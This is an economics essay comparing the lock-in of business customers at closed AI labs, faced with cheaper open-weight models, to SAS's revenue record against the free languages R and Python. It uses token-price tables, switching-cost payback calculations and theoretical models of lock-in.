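# Open-weight AI models and customer lock-in at closed AI companies, compared with enterprise analytics software

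## Closed models, open-weight models and what lock-in means

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large AI models, keep the resulting parameters (the "weights") to themselves and sell access. Customers can use these closed models only through the developer or its licensed partners. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the models. In late 2026 the best of these open-weight models trail the best closed models by a few months and often cost less to use. This raises the question of whether open-weight models weaken the hold that closed labs (companies whose main product is access to closed models) have on business customers. Statistical software offers a partial precedent, since the free languages R and Python have long competed with the paid products of SAS.

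Suppose a software company uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to draft replies to support requests. It pays by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. The price is $4 per million tokens the company sends and $20 per million the model writes (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). If the company sends a billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back, it owes $4,000 for input and $4,000 for output. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, costs half as much per token through Moonshot's own service (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol has the same list price as Kimi. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude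 Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens, input / output | Monthly bill in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8 / $40 | $16,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4 / $20 | $8,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | $2 / $10 | $4,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $2 / $10 | $4,000 |

So the company could save $48,000 a year by moving to either Kimi or a cheaper closed model. Both figures assume that every model needs the same number of tokens for the job, which is rarely true. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compared Kimi K3, the version Moonshot released in July, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi's list prices were 40% lower for input and 50% lower for output, but it used more tokens, so running the same set of tests on it cost only 29% less.

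### How a business reaches a model

The company's software sends its requests through an API, an interface that carries text to a model on someone else's computers and brings the answer back, so the customer never handles the model itself. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual bill as the sum of four charges: for the text sent, the text returned, the "reasoning" text that some models generate while working towards an answer, and cached text, meaning instructions that recur from one request to the next. Cached text is far cheaper ($0.20 per million tokens instead of $4 on Opus 5.5), so a company that sends the same long instructions with every request pays much less than the table suggests.

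Inference providers are firms that run models and sell the output. The developer of a closed model decides which firms can provide it. The price list *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the tracker ModelIndex.ai, showed Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all selling Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40 the day after its release, so customers could not save money by switching sellers. Any firm can sell an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 inference providers in early 2025 and 90 by the end of that year. Most served open-weight models, and more than 20 sold some of the same ones, so a customer who dislikes one of these sellers can switch to another and keep the same model.

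A gateway such as OpenRouter or Vercel AI Gateway gives access to many models through one API, so customers do not have to connect to each provider separately. OpenRouter can send a request to whichever provider is cheapest or fastest, and can fall back on another model if the chosen one fails. In 2025 it charged a 5.5% fee on the credit customers bought. Demirer and colleagues argue that gateways lower switching costs and so increase competition. Gateway customers may therefore switch more readily than the average business.

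### Three ways to use an open-weight model

A business can run the model on its own machines, buy it as a service from a large cloud company, or buy it from a specialist inference provider. (Developers such as Moonshot sell access to their own open-weight models too, and a customer who buys that way is in much the same position as a customer of a closed lab, except that other sellers exist.)

Running the model in-house gives a customer the most control but costs the most up front. The weights are free to download, but the model is large. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot made it by training Kimi K3 further, so guides to running K3 give a fair idea of the hardware it needs. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running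 models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight comparable AMD chips. It says the model "can barely fit" on a single server with eight B300s. For production traffic, vLLM's *Kimi K3* calls for several servers.

Whether this saves money depends on volume. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, measured about 6,100 tokens per second on each chip at a comfortable speed for users. Chips rent for $2.26 to $3.00 an hour, so a million tokens, input and output together, would cost 10 to 14 cents. That is a tiny fraction of any price in the table, but it applies only to chips that are busy around the clock. At the measured speed, eight chips would finish the support company's monthly work in about seven hours, yet renting them for the month at $3.00 an hour would cost about $17,300, more than twice its Opus bill. Its traffic would have to more than double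 before one rented server undercut Opus, and more than quadruple before it undercut Moonshot's own service, even without counting engineers or a spare machine. SemiAnalysis tested coding agents, so the figures for drafting letters would differ, but probably not by enough to make renting cheaper for a small user.

A cloud company or a specialist spreads that cost over many customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell open-weight models through APIs. They can also give a bank or a hospital documented data handling and a contractual partner who is liable if something goes wrong, neither of which comes with a downloaded file. Specialists such as Together AI, Cerebras and Groq mostly serve only open-weight models and compete on speed, reliability and price. Computing capacity matters at least as much as the weights. Taboga notes that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days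 of releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked the computers to serve them.

### Open weights and open source

Open-weight models are often less open than free software. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for models published with their training data and code, which allow others to study and reproduce them. The research institute Ai2 publishes its OLMo models this way. Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the data for its Nemotron models. The better-known developers on Lambert's list, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, publish only the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Some licences also restrict commercial use, as Gillin notes in *Open-weight models are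 the hottest thing in AI* (2026).

A business that holds a copy of the weights can adapt the model and keep running it whatever the developer does next. But it cannot rebuild the model from scratch the way a programmer can rebuild R from its source code, and it will probably depend on the same few developers for the next version. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that where data and code stay private, the developer's design decisions become everyone else's defaults.

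Some closed labs also publish open-weight models. OpenAI has published the GPT-OSS models and Google the Gemma models, while both sell stronger closed ones. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on December 1, 2026.

### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. He used an index that rates old and new models on one scale, and for each open-weight model he counted back to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Closed labs may have had models that strong in private for longer, which would make the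 gap in know-how larger but would not change what customers could buy.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. *How far behind are open models?* pools 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. The most likely explanation is that developers tune their models to the public tests, knowingly or not, which would make the eight-to-ten-month figure the better guide for buyers.

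An average also hides large differences between tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, almost level with Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, lists weaker results. Kimi scored 31.5 on rebuilding entire programs, against 65.0 for a closed model, and 39.4 on a hard exam taken without tools, against 65.8. The support company may not care about either result. Dheeraj Pandey, whose firm DevRev sells customer-support software, told Gillin that open-weight and frontier models achieve almost the same accuracy on the business tasks in DevRev's own benchmark. Pandey has products to sell, but the claim is plausible for routine work, because once a model is good enough to draft a refund letter, a three-month lag on the hardest problems matters little to the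 customer.

### Switching costs and lock-in

A switching cost is whatever a customer must spend, risk or give up to replace one supplier with another. For AI models, part of that cost is now very small because many providers accept requests in the format that OpenAI's API uses. Willison tried Kimi from an existing program by giving the program a new web address, a key and the model's name. A larger part of the cost comes from what a business has built around the old model. Taboga lists accumulated conversation histories, permissions and connections to other software, and collections of prompts and tests that staff have tuned to one model. Much of this is in the harness, the software that builds prompts, calls tools and handles errors. For example, Kimi K3 occasionally produces tool requests in a format that its own software isn't designed to handle, so the vLLM guide advises users to check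 each request and try again. A harness written for another model may not include that check.

A customer is locked in when it stays because switching costs outweigh the gain from a better or cheaper rival. The customer switches if *g* × *T* is greater than *S*, where *g* is the monthly gain from the rival, counting quality as well as price, *T* is the number of months the customer expects that gain to last, and *S* is the one-off cost of switching. It is locked in if *g* is positive but *g* × *T* is less than *S*. If *g* is zero or negative, the customer prefers what it has and would stay even if switching were free.

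Suppose Kimi's drafts are as good as Claude's, so that *g* is the $4,000 saved each month, and rebuilding and retesting the support system would cost $60,000. Over one year the gain is $48,000, which is less than the cost of switching, so the company stays and is locked in. Over two years the gain is $96,000, and the company should move. The time horizon matters a great deal because a better or cheaper model may appear within months. If instead Kimi's drafts need corrections that take $5,000 of staff time a month, *g* is minus $1,000, and the company is right to stay however little switching would cost. In both cases where the company stays, an outsider who looks only at the payments sees the same $8,000 a month going to Anthropic.

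Much of the evidence is ambiguous in this way. In their 2025 data, Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones of similar measured intelligence, yet accounted for less than 30% of the tokens. They infer that the two kinds of model differ in ways that intelligence tests don't measure. Taboga interprets similar data from the same gateway as a sign that customers pay for reliability and integration, and also to avoid the cost of migrating. Only avoiding the cost of migrating is lock-in. A guarantee of good service is part of the product, and a new customer would value it too, whereas a library of prompts tuned to Claude matters only to someone who already uses Claude. New customers' choices are therefore a useful check, because they have little to lose by picking either kind of model. Some buyers pay for the strongest model by choice, including the writer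 behind the newsletter Interconnects, despite the progress of open models.

### Four meanings of "threat"

People who call open-weight models a threat to closed labs may mean that the labs will lose token share, their fraction of all the text that models process. A lab can lose token share while its sales boom. Taboga estimates that closed models from four American companies fell from 64% of tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, while the number of tokens they processed rose nearly fortyfold.

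Spending share, the fraction of all money paid, can differ from token share. If open-weight tokens cost a tenth as much as closed ones, open-weight models with half the tokens account for only about 9% of spending. The Open Source Initiative cites Mozilla's figures of 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue for open-weight models.

Open-weight models might also force closed labs to lower their prices. A lab that cuts prices to keep its customers may keep both of its shares steady, so the pressure would not show up in either. Franzen reported that Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than the model it replaced, but competition from other closed labs or cheaper computing could explain the cut just as well as competition from Kimi.

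Lower profit is also a separate matter. If a lab's price falls from $10 to $8 per million tokens while its serving cost falls from $5 to $2, it earns more on each token. Profit can also drop for reasons unrelated to open-weight models, such as a more expensive training run.

None of the four measures lock-in directly, either. A lab's token share could halve because new customers choose open-weight models, even if every existing customer stays. A locked-in customer may still get a lower price if the lab charges everyone the same and cuts its rates to win new customers.

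## Economic theory of locked-in customers and free rivals

Since the 1980s, economists have studied lock-in with simple mathematical models, in many of which a customer buys the same product twice. These models explain why a supplier may sell to new customers at a loss and overcharge existing ones, and when a free or cheaper rival prevents this. How locked in a real customer of a closed lab is depends on costs and volumes that have to be measured.

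### Low prices first, higher prices later

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the field, starts from a simple case in which two identical suppliers compete for one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs either supplier *c*₁ in the first period and *c*₂ in the second. A customer who changes supplier between the periods bears a switching cost of *s*. Neither supplier can commit in the first period to a price for the second.

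In the second period, the supplier that already has the customer can charge just under *c*₂ + *s*. Its rival would offer *c*₂, but switching would cost the customer another *s*, so the customer stays and the supplier makes a profit of *s*. Both suppliers anticipate this profit, so they compete for the customer in the first period until the price falls to *c*₁ − *s*.

Suppose a service costs $1 to provide in each of two periods, and switching providers costs the customer 50 cents. The customer pays 50 cents in the first period and $1.50 in the second, for a total of $2, which equals the cost of providing the service. The customer is locked in during the second period but pays no more in total than if switching were free.

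This favorable result is fragile. Farrell and Klemperer point out that customers buy too much while the price is low and too little once it is high. Suppliers may spend their expected profit on advertising instead of discounts, which leaves customers worse off without making suppliers richer. A supplier can also exploit a locked-in customer by lowering quality without changing the price. A closed lab could do this by slowing its answers or tightening usage limits, so stable prices don't prove that existing customers are getting a fair deal. The early discount also depends on having two equally good suppliers. A lab that is well ahead when a customer first signs up has little reason to give away its later profits through an early discount.

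Richer models mostly suggest that switching costs raise prices and profits overall. But Farrell and Klemperer knew of no convincing evidence from real markets on profits, only a supportive laboratory experiment.

### New customers protect old ones

A supplier that charges everyone the same price cannot raise it for old customers alone. Suppose a closed model costs $1 per unit to serve, rivals sell theirs for $1, and every customer thinks the closed model is worth 40 cents more. A new customer will pay up to $1.40. An old customer who would lose 50 cents by switching will pay up to $1.90. If the lab has 100 old customers and every customer buys one unit, it earns $90 by charging $1.90 and giving up on new customers. At $1.40 it earns 40 cents from each customer, so the lower price is more profitable once there are more than 125 new customers.

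Another reason for the lab to keep its price low is that the new customers it attracts now will be locked in later. In a model by Beggs and Klemperer, described in the survey, two similar suppliers each charge all customers a single price. The price they settle on is lower when the market grows faster, when individual customers leave the market sooner, and when suppliers give more weight to future profit. It is higher when the products differ more.

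AI use has grown very fast. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly traffic on the gateway OpenRouter rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. Some of this growth must come from existing customers using more, and they may be locked in, so the number of new customers has probably grown less than traffic. Still, a lab that raised its list price during such growth would lose a lot of new business. Labs will be more tempted to raise prices when growth slows.

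Customers who negotiate their own contracts don't have this protection. The lab knows who they are and can charge them according to how hard they would find it to leave. (They also tend to be large, which helps them in other ways.)

Lock-in can help small newcomers. A supplier with many locked-in customers loses a lot of revenue when it cuts its price, so a smaller rival can often undercut it and win new customers. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs make it easier to enter a market on a small scale but harder to take customers from an established supplier. Open-weight models may therefore gain ground first among businesses just starting to use AI.

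### When a move pays for itself

For a customer who pays by the token, the gain from switching depends mainly on volume. If the customer uses *V* million tokens a month and the price difference is *d* per million tokens, switching saves *V* × *d* a month. The customer recovers a one-time switching cost of *S* after *S* / (*Vd*) months.

In OpenRouter's usage data for 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open-weight models $0.23, so the difference, *d*, was $1.63. If rebuilding and retesting its software cost $400,000, a customer that uses 50 billion tokens a month would save $81,500 a month by switching and recover its money in about five months. A customer that uses 1 billion tokens a month would save only $1,630 a month and need more than 20 years.

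The cheaper model may also perform worse. If its mistakes cost the customer *q* dollars per million tokens in corrections and lost sales, the move pays for itself after *S* / (*V*(*d* − *q*)) months. If *q* is at least *d*, the move never pays for itself.

| Case | Gain per million tokens | Payback at 50 billion tokens a month | Payback at 1 billion tokens a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prices, equal quality | $1.63 | 5 months | 245 months |
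| Closed price halves | $0.70 | 11 months | 571 months |
| 2025 prices, mistakes cost $1 | $0.63 | 13 months | 635 months |
| Closed price halves, mistakes cost $1 | −$0.30 | Never | Never |

A closed lab can make leaving much less attractive by cutting its own price, without raising switching costs. Modest differences in quality matter just as much. An extra dollar of staff time per million tokens delays the payback on switching more than halving the closed lab's price does.

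The large customer's advantage depends on the assumption that both customers face the same *S*. A company that uses 50 times as many tokens may have many more applications to rebuild. If *S* rose in proportion to volume, both customers would need the same five months. *S* probably rises with volume, but less than proportionally, because a company can reuse one set of tests, but each application has its own prompts.

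If the small customer's use grows by 10% a month, it recovers the $400,000 in about 34 months instead of 245.

### A rival that sells nothing

The same arithmetic gives the highest price a closed lab can charge before a customer gains by leaving. If the customer looks *T* months ahead, that price is the open-weight price, plus *q*, plus *S* / (*VT*), which is the switching cost spread over the tokens the customer will use in that time. With equal quality and a one-year horizon, the limit is $0.23 + $0.67, or $0.90 per million tokens, for the large customer and about $33.56 for the small one.

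So at the average closed price of $1.86, the large customer should leave unless the closed model's better work is worth at least 96 cents per million tokens. The small customer would accept almost any price, but it is protected by the lab's need to offer a price that other customers will accept.

In Farrell and Klemperer's two-period model, the rival sells nothing in the second period, but its offer of *c*₂ limits what the locked-in customer's supplier can charge. If the rival's cost fell by 10 cents, the customer's price would also fall by 10 cents. Open-weight models could therefore save businesses a lot of money even if they process very few of those businesses' tokens.

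Having many sellers strengthens this effect. Farrell and Klemperer describe a model by Chen in which a customer has only one other supplier to turn to, and that supplier can profit even from customers it has just won. Taylor extended the model to three or more suppliers and found that they compete this profit away. Competition among the many sellers of an open-weight model should likewise keep its price close to the cost of running it, whereas a second closed lab would limit prices less.

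The threat to leave has to be credible, though. A lab has little to fear from a model that the customer has never tested or that no provider has the capacity to serve. The customer can make the threat more credible by paying the switching cost early. Suppose the large customer spends $400,000 to make its software work with both models. If the models are equal in quality, the most the lab can charge falls from $0.90 to $0.23. If the lab had been charging $0.90 and cuts its price to $0.23, the customer saves $33,000 a month and recovers the $400,000 in about a year without switching models.

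This works best when most of the switching cost is learning, which the customer does only once. If every new version of a model needs fresh prompts and tests, the customer has to keep paying to maintain its alternative. Public price lists create another problem, because when one customer's threat lowers the price for everybody, the others benefit without spending anything. Farrell and Klemperer note that customers may then switch less than would be best for customers and suppliers as a whole.

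### Windows against Linux

The models so far treat the rival as another business, but *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) studies a company whose competitor gives its product away. The motivating example is Microsoft's Windows competing with the free operating system Linux.

In each period of the model, a new group of buyers chooses between paying for Windows and downloading Linux. Each system becomes more valuable as more people use it, because users report faults and other companies write programs for it. Linux gains more from each additional user than Windows does, but Windows starts ahead. Buyers compare only what the two systems offer today, while Microsoft plans ahead. An extra copy of either system costs nothing to make.

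No buyer will pay more for Windows than its extra value over Linux, so Linux lowers the price of Windows. If Microsoft maximised its profit in each period separately, it would sell to half of the new buyers. The other half would take Linux, which would improve faster and eventually overtake Windows. If Microsoft plans ahead instead, it charges less, keeps more users and so preserves its lead. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat show that under a wide range of conditions Windows can survive this way forever, however quickly Linux improves with use.

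Switching costs play no part in this result, since every buyer is new. A paid product can keep most of a market for decades against a free one without locking in any customers, so a closed lab's lasting market share would not by itself be evidence of lock-in.

In the Windows model, if the benefit of past users fades too quickly, Microsoft can't stay ahead even by giving Windows away. Microsoft also has to leave the market if enough people who would have bought Windows commit to Linux and Linux improves fast enough with use. A fixed development cost in every period makes failure more likely. Closed labs may be more exposed than Microsoft was, because AI models become outdated quickly and are expensive to develop. However, a lab's lead comes largely from its spending on training, and the Windows model leaves out the option of spending more to improve a product.

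Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat offer some evidence for the claim about committed buyers. Across 22 countries, Linux server sales were higher relative to Windows where government organisations promoted open-source software. The sample is tiny, and governments may well promote software that is already popular in their countries. The comparison also doesn't show whether Windows would survive in the long run.

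### Lock-in as a strategy

Zhu and Zhou, in *Lock-in Strategy in Software Competition*, find that a company usually shouldn't make its product hard to leave when its rival is free and its customers think ahead.

The model has two periods, in which a vendor's paid product competes with an open-source product whose price is always zero. Customers differ in their tastes and in how much they can pay. Without switching costs, the vendor charges ½ in each period (in the model's units), attracts a quarter of the customers and earns a total profit of ¼. With a small switching cost *s*, it charges ½ − *s* in the first period and ½ + *s* in the second, but keeps the same customers and still earns ¼. Customers foresee the increase and could use the free product in both periods, so they buy only if the first-period discount offsets it.

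*Lock-In Strategy in Software Competition* finds that larger switching costs reduce the vendor's profit. Zhou and Zhu (2006) explain why in an earlier version, *Platform Battle with Lock-in*. The vendor has to offer a very low price at the start, which attracts customers who "eat and run", leaving because they can't afford the later price. The vendor would do better if it could promise a steady price, but nobody has reason to believe such a promise. Open-source software doesn't have this problem. *Lock-In Strategy in Software Competition* also finds that lock-in lowers the total benefit to society, although some customers gain.

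The result reverses if customers think only about the first period, and the vendor then profits from locking them in. Zhou and Zhu give the example of a chief information officer who wants good results this year and may have moved to another company by the time the price goes up. This seems realistic, and it makes the theory hard to apply without knowing how businesses choose their suppliers.

When two paid products compete for customers who think ahead, both vendors can profit from lock-in if customers can pay a lot and differ widely in how much they can pay. Zhou and Zhu suggest that statistical software may be such a market. If they are right, SAS had good reason to lock in customers while its main rivals also charged for their software, and less reason once R and Python became serious alternatives.

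### When the free product costs money to run

In both economic models of software, serving an extra user costs nothing. But every answer from an AI model has to be computed on expensive chips, whether or not the weights are free.

Suppose, in Zhu and Zhou's model without switching costs, that the open product costs *h* to run and the paid product costs *c* to supply. The vendor's most profitable price becomes (1 + *h* + *c*)/2, and its margin becomes (1 + *h* − *c*)/2. If the two costs are equal, the margin is still ½ and nothing important changes. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat make the same point about equal costs in their model. If the open product costs more, the vendor's margin rises by half the difference, and if it costs less, the margin falls by half the difference. For closed labs, then, the relative cost of running the two models matters more than the open model being free to download.

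For a customer that runs a large model on its own machines and leaves them idle most of the day, *h* is very high. Technical skill matters too. *Competition between open source and proprietary software* (2015) describes a market in which the open product attracts the most technically able users and the company targets those with less skill. Inference providers reduce both problems by sharing machines among customers and doing the technical work. *Competition Among Proprietary and Open-Source Software Firms* (August, Chen and Zhu, 2021) studies a similar arrangement in business software, where companies that sell services built on open-source code compete with established vendors.

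Running costs also make Microsoft's defence of Windows less effective for a closed AI lab. Microsoft could give copies away to protect its lead and lose only the revenue it might have earned from them. A closed lab that gives away tokens has to pay for the computing, and that cost grows with every customer who accepts the offer.

The promise that the product will stay free is also weaker for open-weight models. The price of using one can rise if chips become scarce, though competition stops any one seller from charging much more than the others. More importantly, the promise covers only the version that is already public. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025 but launched Muse Spark in 2026 without releasing its weights. Linux users face much less of this risk because anyone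 can continue to develop the code.

### A model built for AI

Xu and colleagues model lock-in that comes from experience. An established developer sells access to an AI model, and another company adapts that model for its own users. A new developer with a low price enters in the second period. The established developer chooses its fee and how open to be. Openness here covers documentation and tools as well as weights, so even a closed lab can be more or less open.

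Openness makes the established developer's model easier to adapt, which encourages the customer to use it more. But some of what the developer publishes, such as configurations and tools, also helps the customer adapt the newcomer's model later. As the customer uses the first model more, it also learns more about that model's strengths and failures. This knowledge discourages switching because, in the basic version of the theory, it is useless with any other model.

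When both developers charge the low fee in the second period, the customer stays if *k* × *Q* is at least as large as the developer's first-period openness. *Q* is how much the customer used the model in the first period, and *k* is how much each unit of use reduces the later cost of adapting it. The developer has three options:

- **Harvest.** It charges a high fee, opens up fully and lets the customer go in the second period. This is best when *k* is low.
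- **Defend.** It charges the same high fee but restricts openness so that the customer stays. This is best at middling values.
- **Dominate.** It charges a low fee so that the customer uses the model heavily and learns a lot about it. The customer then stays even though the developer is fairly open. This is best when *k* is high.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. Under their formulas, Defend becomes the best choice once *k* passes about 0.19, and openness drops from 1.5 to about 0.3. Dominate becomes the best choice at about 0.24, and openness jumps to about 1.1. A closed lab may therefore be trying to keep its customers whether it becomes more secretive or becomes more open and cuts its price.

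The customer who stays never faces a price increase. Under Defend the fee falls in the second period, and under Dominate it is low throughout, whereas in Farrell and Klemperer's simple model the price rises. The absence of an increase is partly a result of Xu and colleagues' assumptions. They consider only values of *k* too small for the developer to keep the customer at the high fee once the newcomer arrives, fix the newcomer's fee at the low level, and treat the two AI models as equally capable. Because they assume that lock-in is moderate, their work shows how a developer might behave under that condition but isn't evidence that the condition holds.

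They also find that requiring a developer to be fully open can backfire. A developer that can no longer keep its customer has no reason to charge a low initial fee, so it raises the fee, and the customer may invest less in the product. This problem can disappear if the customer's experience is also useful with the newcomer's model, because the customer is then harder to keep even without the requirement.

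### Predictions that evidence can test

If lock-in keeps businesses with closed labs, new customers should choose open-weight models more often than existing customers with the same kind of work. If both groups choose them equally often, quality or service more likely explains why businesses stay. Among existing customers, heavy users should switch first, unless their switching costs rise in proportion to their usage.

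Xu and colleagues suggest a direct test of whether experience locks customers in. Researchers could give teams different amounts of practice with one model, then have them adapt both that model and a rival to a new task, to the same standard. Practice that reduces the cost of both jobs equally does not tie the customer to the first model, but if it helps only with the familiar model, the difference measures lock-in.

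When a strong open-weight model arrives, closed labs should lower their prices even if few customers leave, and the cuts should be largest for tasks the open model does well. If prices fell equally for every task, cheaper computing could explain the fall just as well. If closed labs start to charge old customers more than new ones for the same service, or raise prices as growth slows, that would support the older theory that sellers offer bargains first and raise prices later.

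Closed labs that compete mainly with open-weight models should also make their products easier to leave, provided that their customers think ahead. If they make leaving harder, either their customers are short-sighted or the labs are more worried about each other than about open-weight models. The record is longer for statistical software, because SAS sold to many of the same organisations before and after free alternatives became good enough to replace it.

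## The market record of SAS against R and Python

SAS Institute had been selling statistical software for 24 years when R, a free language for the same kind of work, reached its first full release in 2000. SAS's revenue roughly tripled between then and 2013, even as many researchers and data analysts turned to other tools. Revenue has hardly grown since, and has fallen after adjusting for inflation.

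### A paid language and two free ones

In the late 1960s Jim Goodnight, a statistician at North Carolina State University, and Tony Barr wrote the software that became SAS to analyse the agriculture department's data. It had more than 100 outside customers when they founded a company with John Sall and Jane Helwig in 1976, according to Forbes (2026). Customers write their analyses in SAS's own language, which combines commands for preparing data with ready-made procedures such as regression. R and Python cannot run these programs, so an organisation that leaves SAS must rewrite them or buy one of the few other products that can run them.

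SAS licenses its software by the year. In the early 1990s a customer took a licence for the basic system and any of more than 20 add-on modules, at a price that depended on the type of computer. At the end of the year it could add modules, drop some or leave. *SAS Institute Inc*, a company history by Bilas and Ingram, cites SAS's own figure that 95% of the Fortune 500 companies with licences renewed them in 1993. At that rate about 60% of customers would remain after ten years. SAS was therefore already very good at keeping large customers before R was a finished product, when its main competitors also charged for their software.

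*The Software Behind the Stats* (Upton, Cai and colleagues, 2026) dates SAS to 1976, its older rival SPSS to 1968, the general-purpose programming language Python to 1991 and R to 2000. Anyone can download, change and share R or Python, and users extend both languages by publishing packages. Muenchen, who has tracked the popularity of such software for years and wrote a guide to R for SAS users, counted about 1,200 commands in version 9.3 of SAS. He estimated that R gained about 27,600 functions in 2015 alone. As he acknowledges, the comparison overstates R's advantage, because one SAS procedure can do the work of many R functions. Still, a statistician looking for a newly published method would probably have found it in R first.

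SPSS lets people run analyses from menus without writing code, and it was more popular than SAS among researchers. IBM bought the maker of SPSS in 2009, so SPSS has no separate revenue record to compare with the rise of R.

### Revenue from 1993 to 2025

SAS is a private company and publishes only the figures it chooses to, as The Register's *Stats king SAS surfs the analytics wave* points out. Nearly every number in the table below originally came from SAS. The numbers are not adjusted for inflation. Bilas and Ingram give most of the early figures, and Forbes gives one from its own past reporting. Later figures come from company statements such as SAS (2010) and SAS (2013), or from news reports that repeat them, including WRAL TechWire (2016) and Bloomberg's *Billionaire Software Pioneer Jim Goodnight Paves Way for Successor*. The most recent figure is from SAS's *2025 Annual Report*.

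| Year | Nominal revenue | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $420 million | Bilas and Ingram |
| 1996 | $600 million | Forbes |
| 1999 | More than $1 billion | Bilas and Ingram |
| 2001 | $1.1 billion | Bilas and Ingram |
| 2004 | $1.53 billion | Bilas and Ingram |
| 2008 | $2.26 billion | SAS |
| 2009 | $2.31 billion | SAS |
| 2010 | $2.43 billion | The Register |
| 2012 | $2.87 billion | SAS |
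| 2013 | $3.02 billion | WRAL TechWire |
| 2014 | $3.09 billion | WRAL TechWire |
| 2015 | $3.16 billion | WRAL TechWire |
| 2016 | $3.2 billion | SAS |
| 2017 | $3.24 billion | SAS |
| 2018 | $3.27 billion | Bloomberg |
| 2019 | $3.1 billion | WRAL TechWire |
| 2020 | $3.0 billion | WRAL TechWire |
| 2025 | More than $3 billion | SAS |

SAS's revenue grew by an average of about 13% a year from 1993 to 2001, 9% from 2001 to 2010, 7.5% from 2010 to 2013 and less than 2% from 2013 to 2018. Companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger, so the early part of the slowdown is weak evidence of R's effect.

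Exchange rates explain some of SAS's slow revenue growth in 2014 and 2015. SAS earned about half its revenue outside the Americas, and those sales were worth less in dollars as the dollar rose. In constant currency, which removes the effect of exchange rates, revenue grew 5.1% in 2014, according to AIwire's *SAS Achieves Record Revenue in 2014* (2015), and 6.4% in 2015. That comes to nearly 12% over the two years, compared with less than 5% in dollars.

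SAS's record looks worse after adjusting for inflation. US consumer prices rose by more than a third between 2013 and 2025, so SAS would have needed over $4 billion in 2025 to match its 2013 revenue in real terms. Its revenue was just over $3 billion, roughly a quarter less.

The Register credited SAS with 35 years of unbroken growth up to 2010. Bilas and Ingram describe sales in 2001 as flat, so any growth that year must have been tiny. The streak had ended by 2019, when revenue was $3.1 billion, about 5% less than in 2018. SAS called that year "relatively flat", but the drop is too large to be a rounding difference, though a change in accounting might explain it. SAS has since stopped giving exact revenue totals.

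Profit may have fallen much further than revenue. Forbes estimated operating income at $300 million in 1996, or 50% of revenue, and puts the profit margin in 2026 at around 10%. The 1996 estimate looks too high, because SAS spent 34% of revenue on research and development in 1993. At that rate, a 50% margin would have left only about a sixth of revenue for sales, support and everything else. But even a 25% margin would have been far higher than the 2026 figure.

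### Market share without the free products

The research firm IDC estimated that SAS earned 27.7% of the revenue in the advanced and predictive analytics software market in 2018, according to figures SAS published. That was more than twice the share of its nearest competitor. SAS had led the category since IDC began tracking it in 1997.

A share of revenue leaves out free software. Suppose all vendors earn $1,000 million in total, of which SAS earns $277 million. If customers who pay SAS's rivals $200 million switch to R, total revenue falls to $800 million and SAS's share rises to nearly 35%, although SAS has gained no customers. If SAS and its rivals instead each lose a fifth of their revenue to R, SAS's share stays at 27.7%.

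IDC could count what companies charged for supporting R or for improved versions of it, but most R users pay nothing for the language. The money they spend on programmers and servers belongs in other categories, so SAS's lead shows only that it outsold other paid products. That lead is also in just one of the categories in which SAS sells software, so the 27.7% and the $3.27 billion cover different sets of products.

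### Job advertisements, articles and polls

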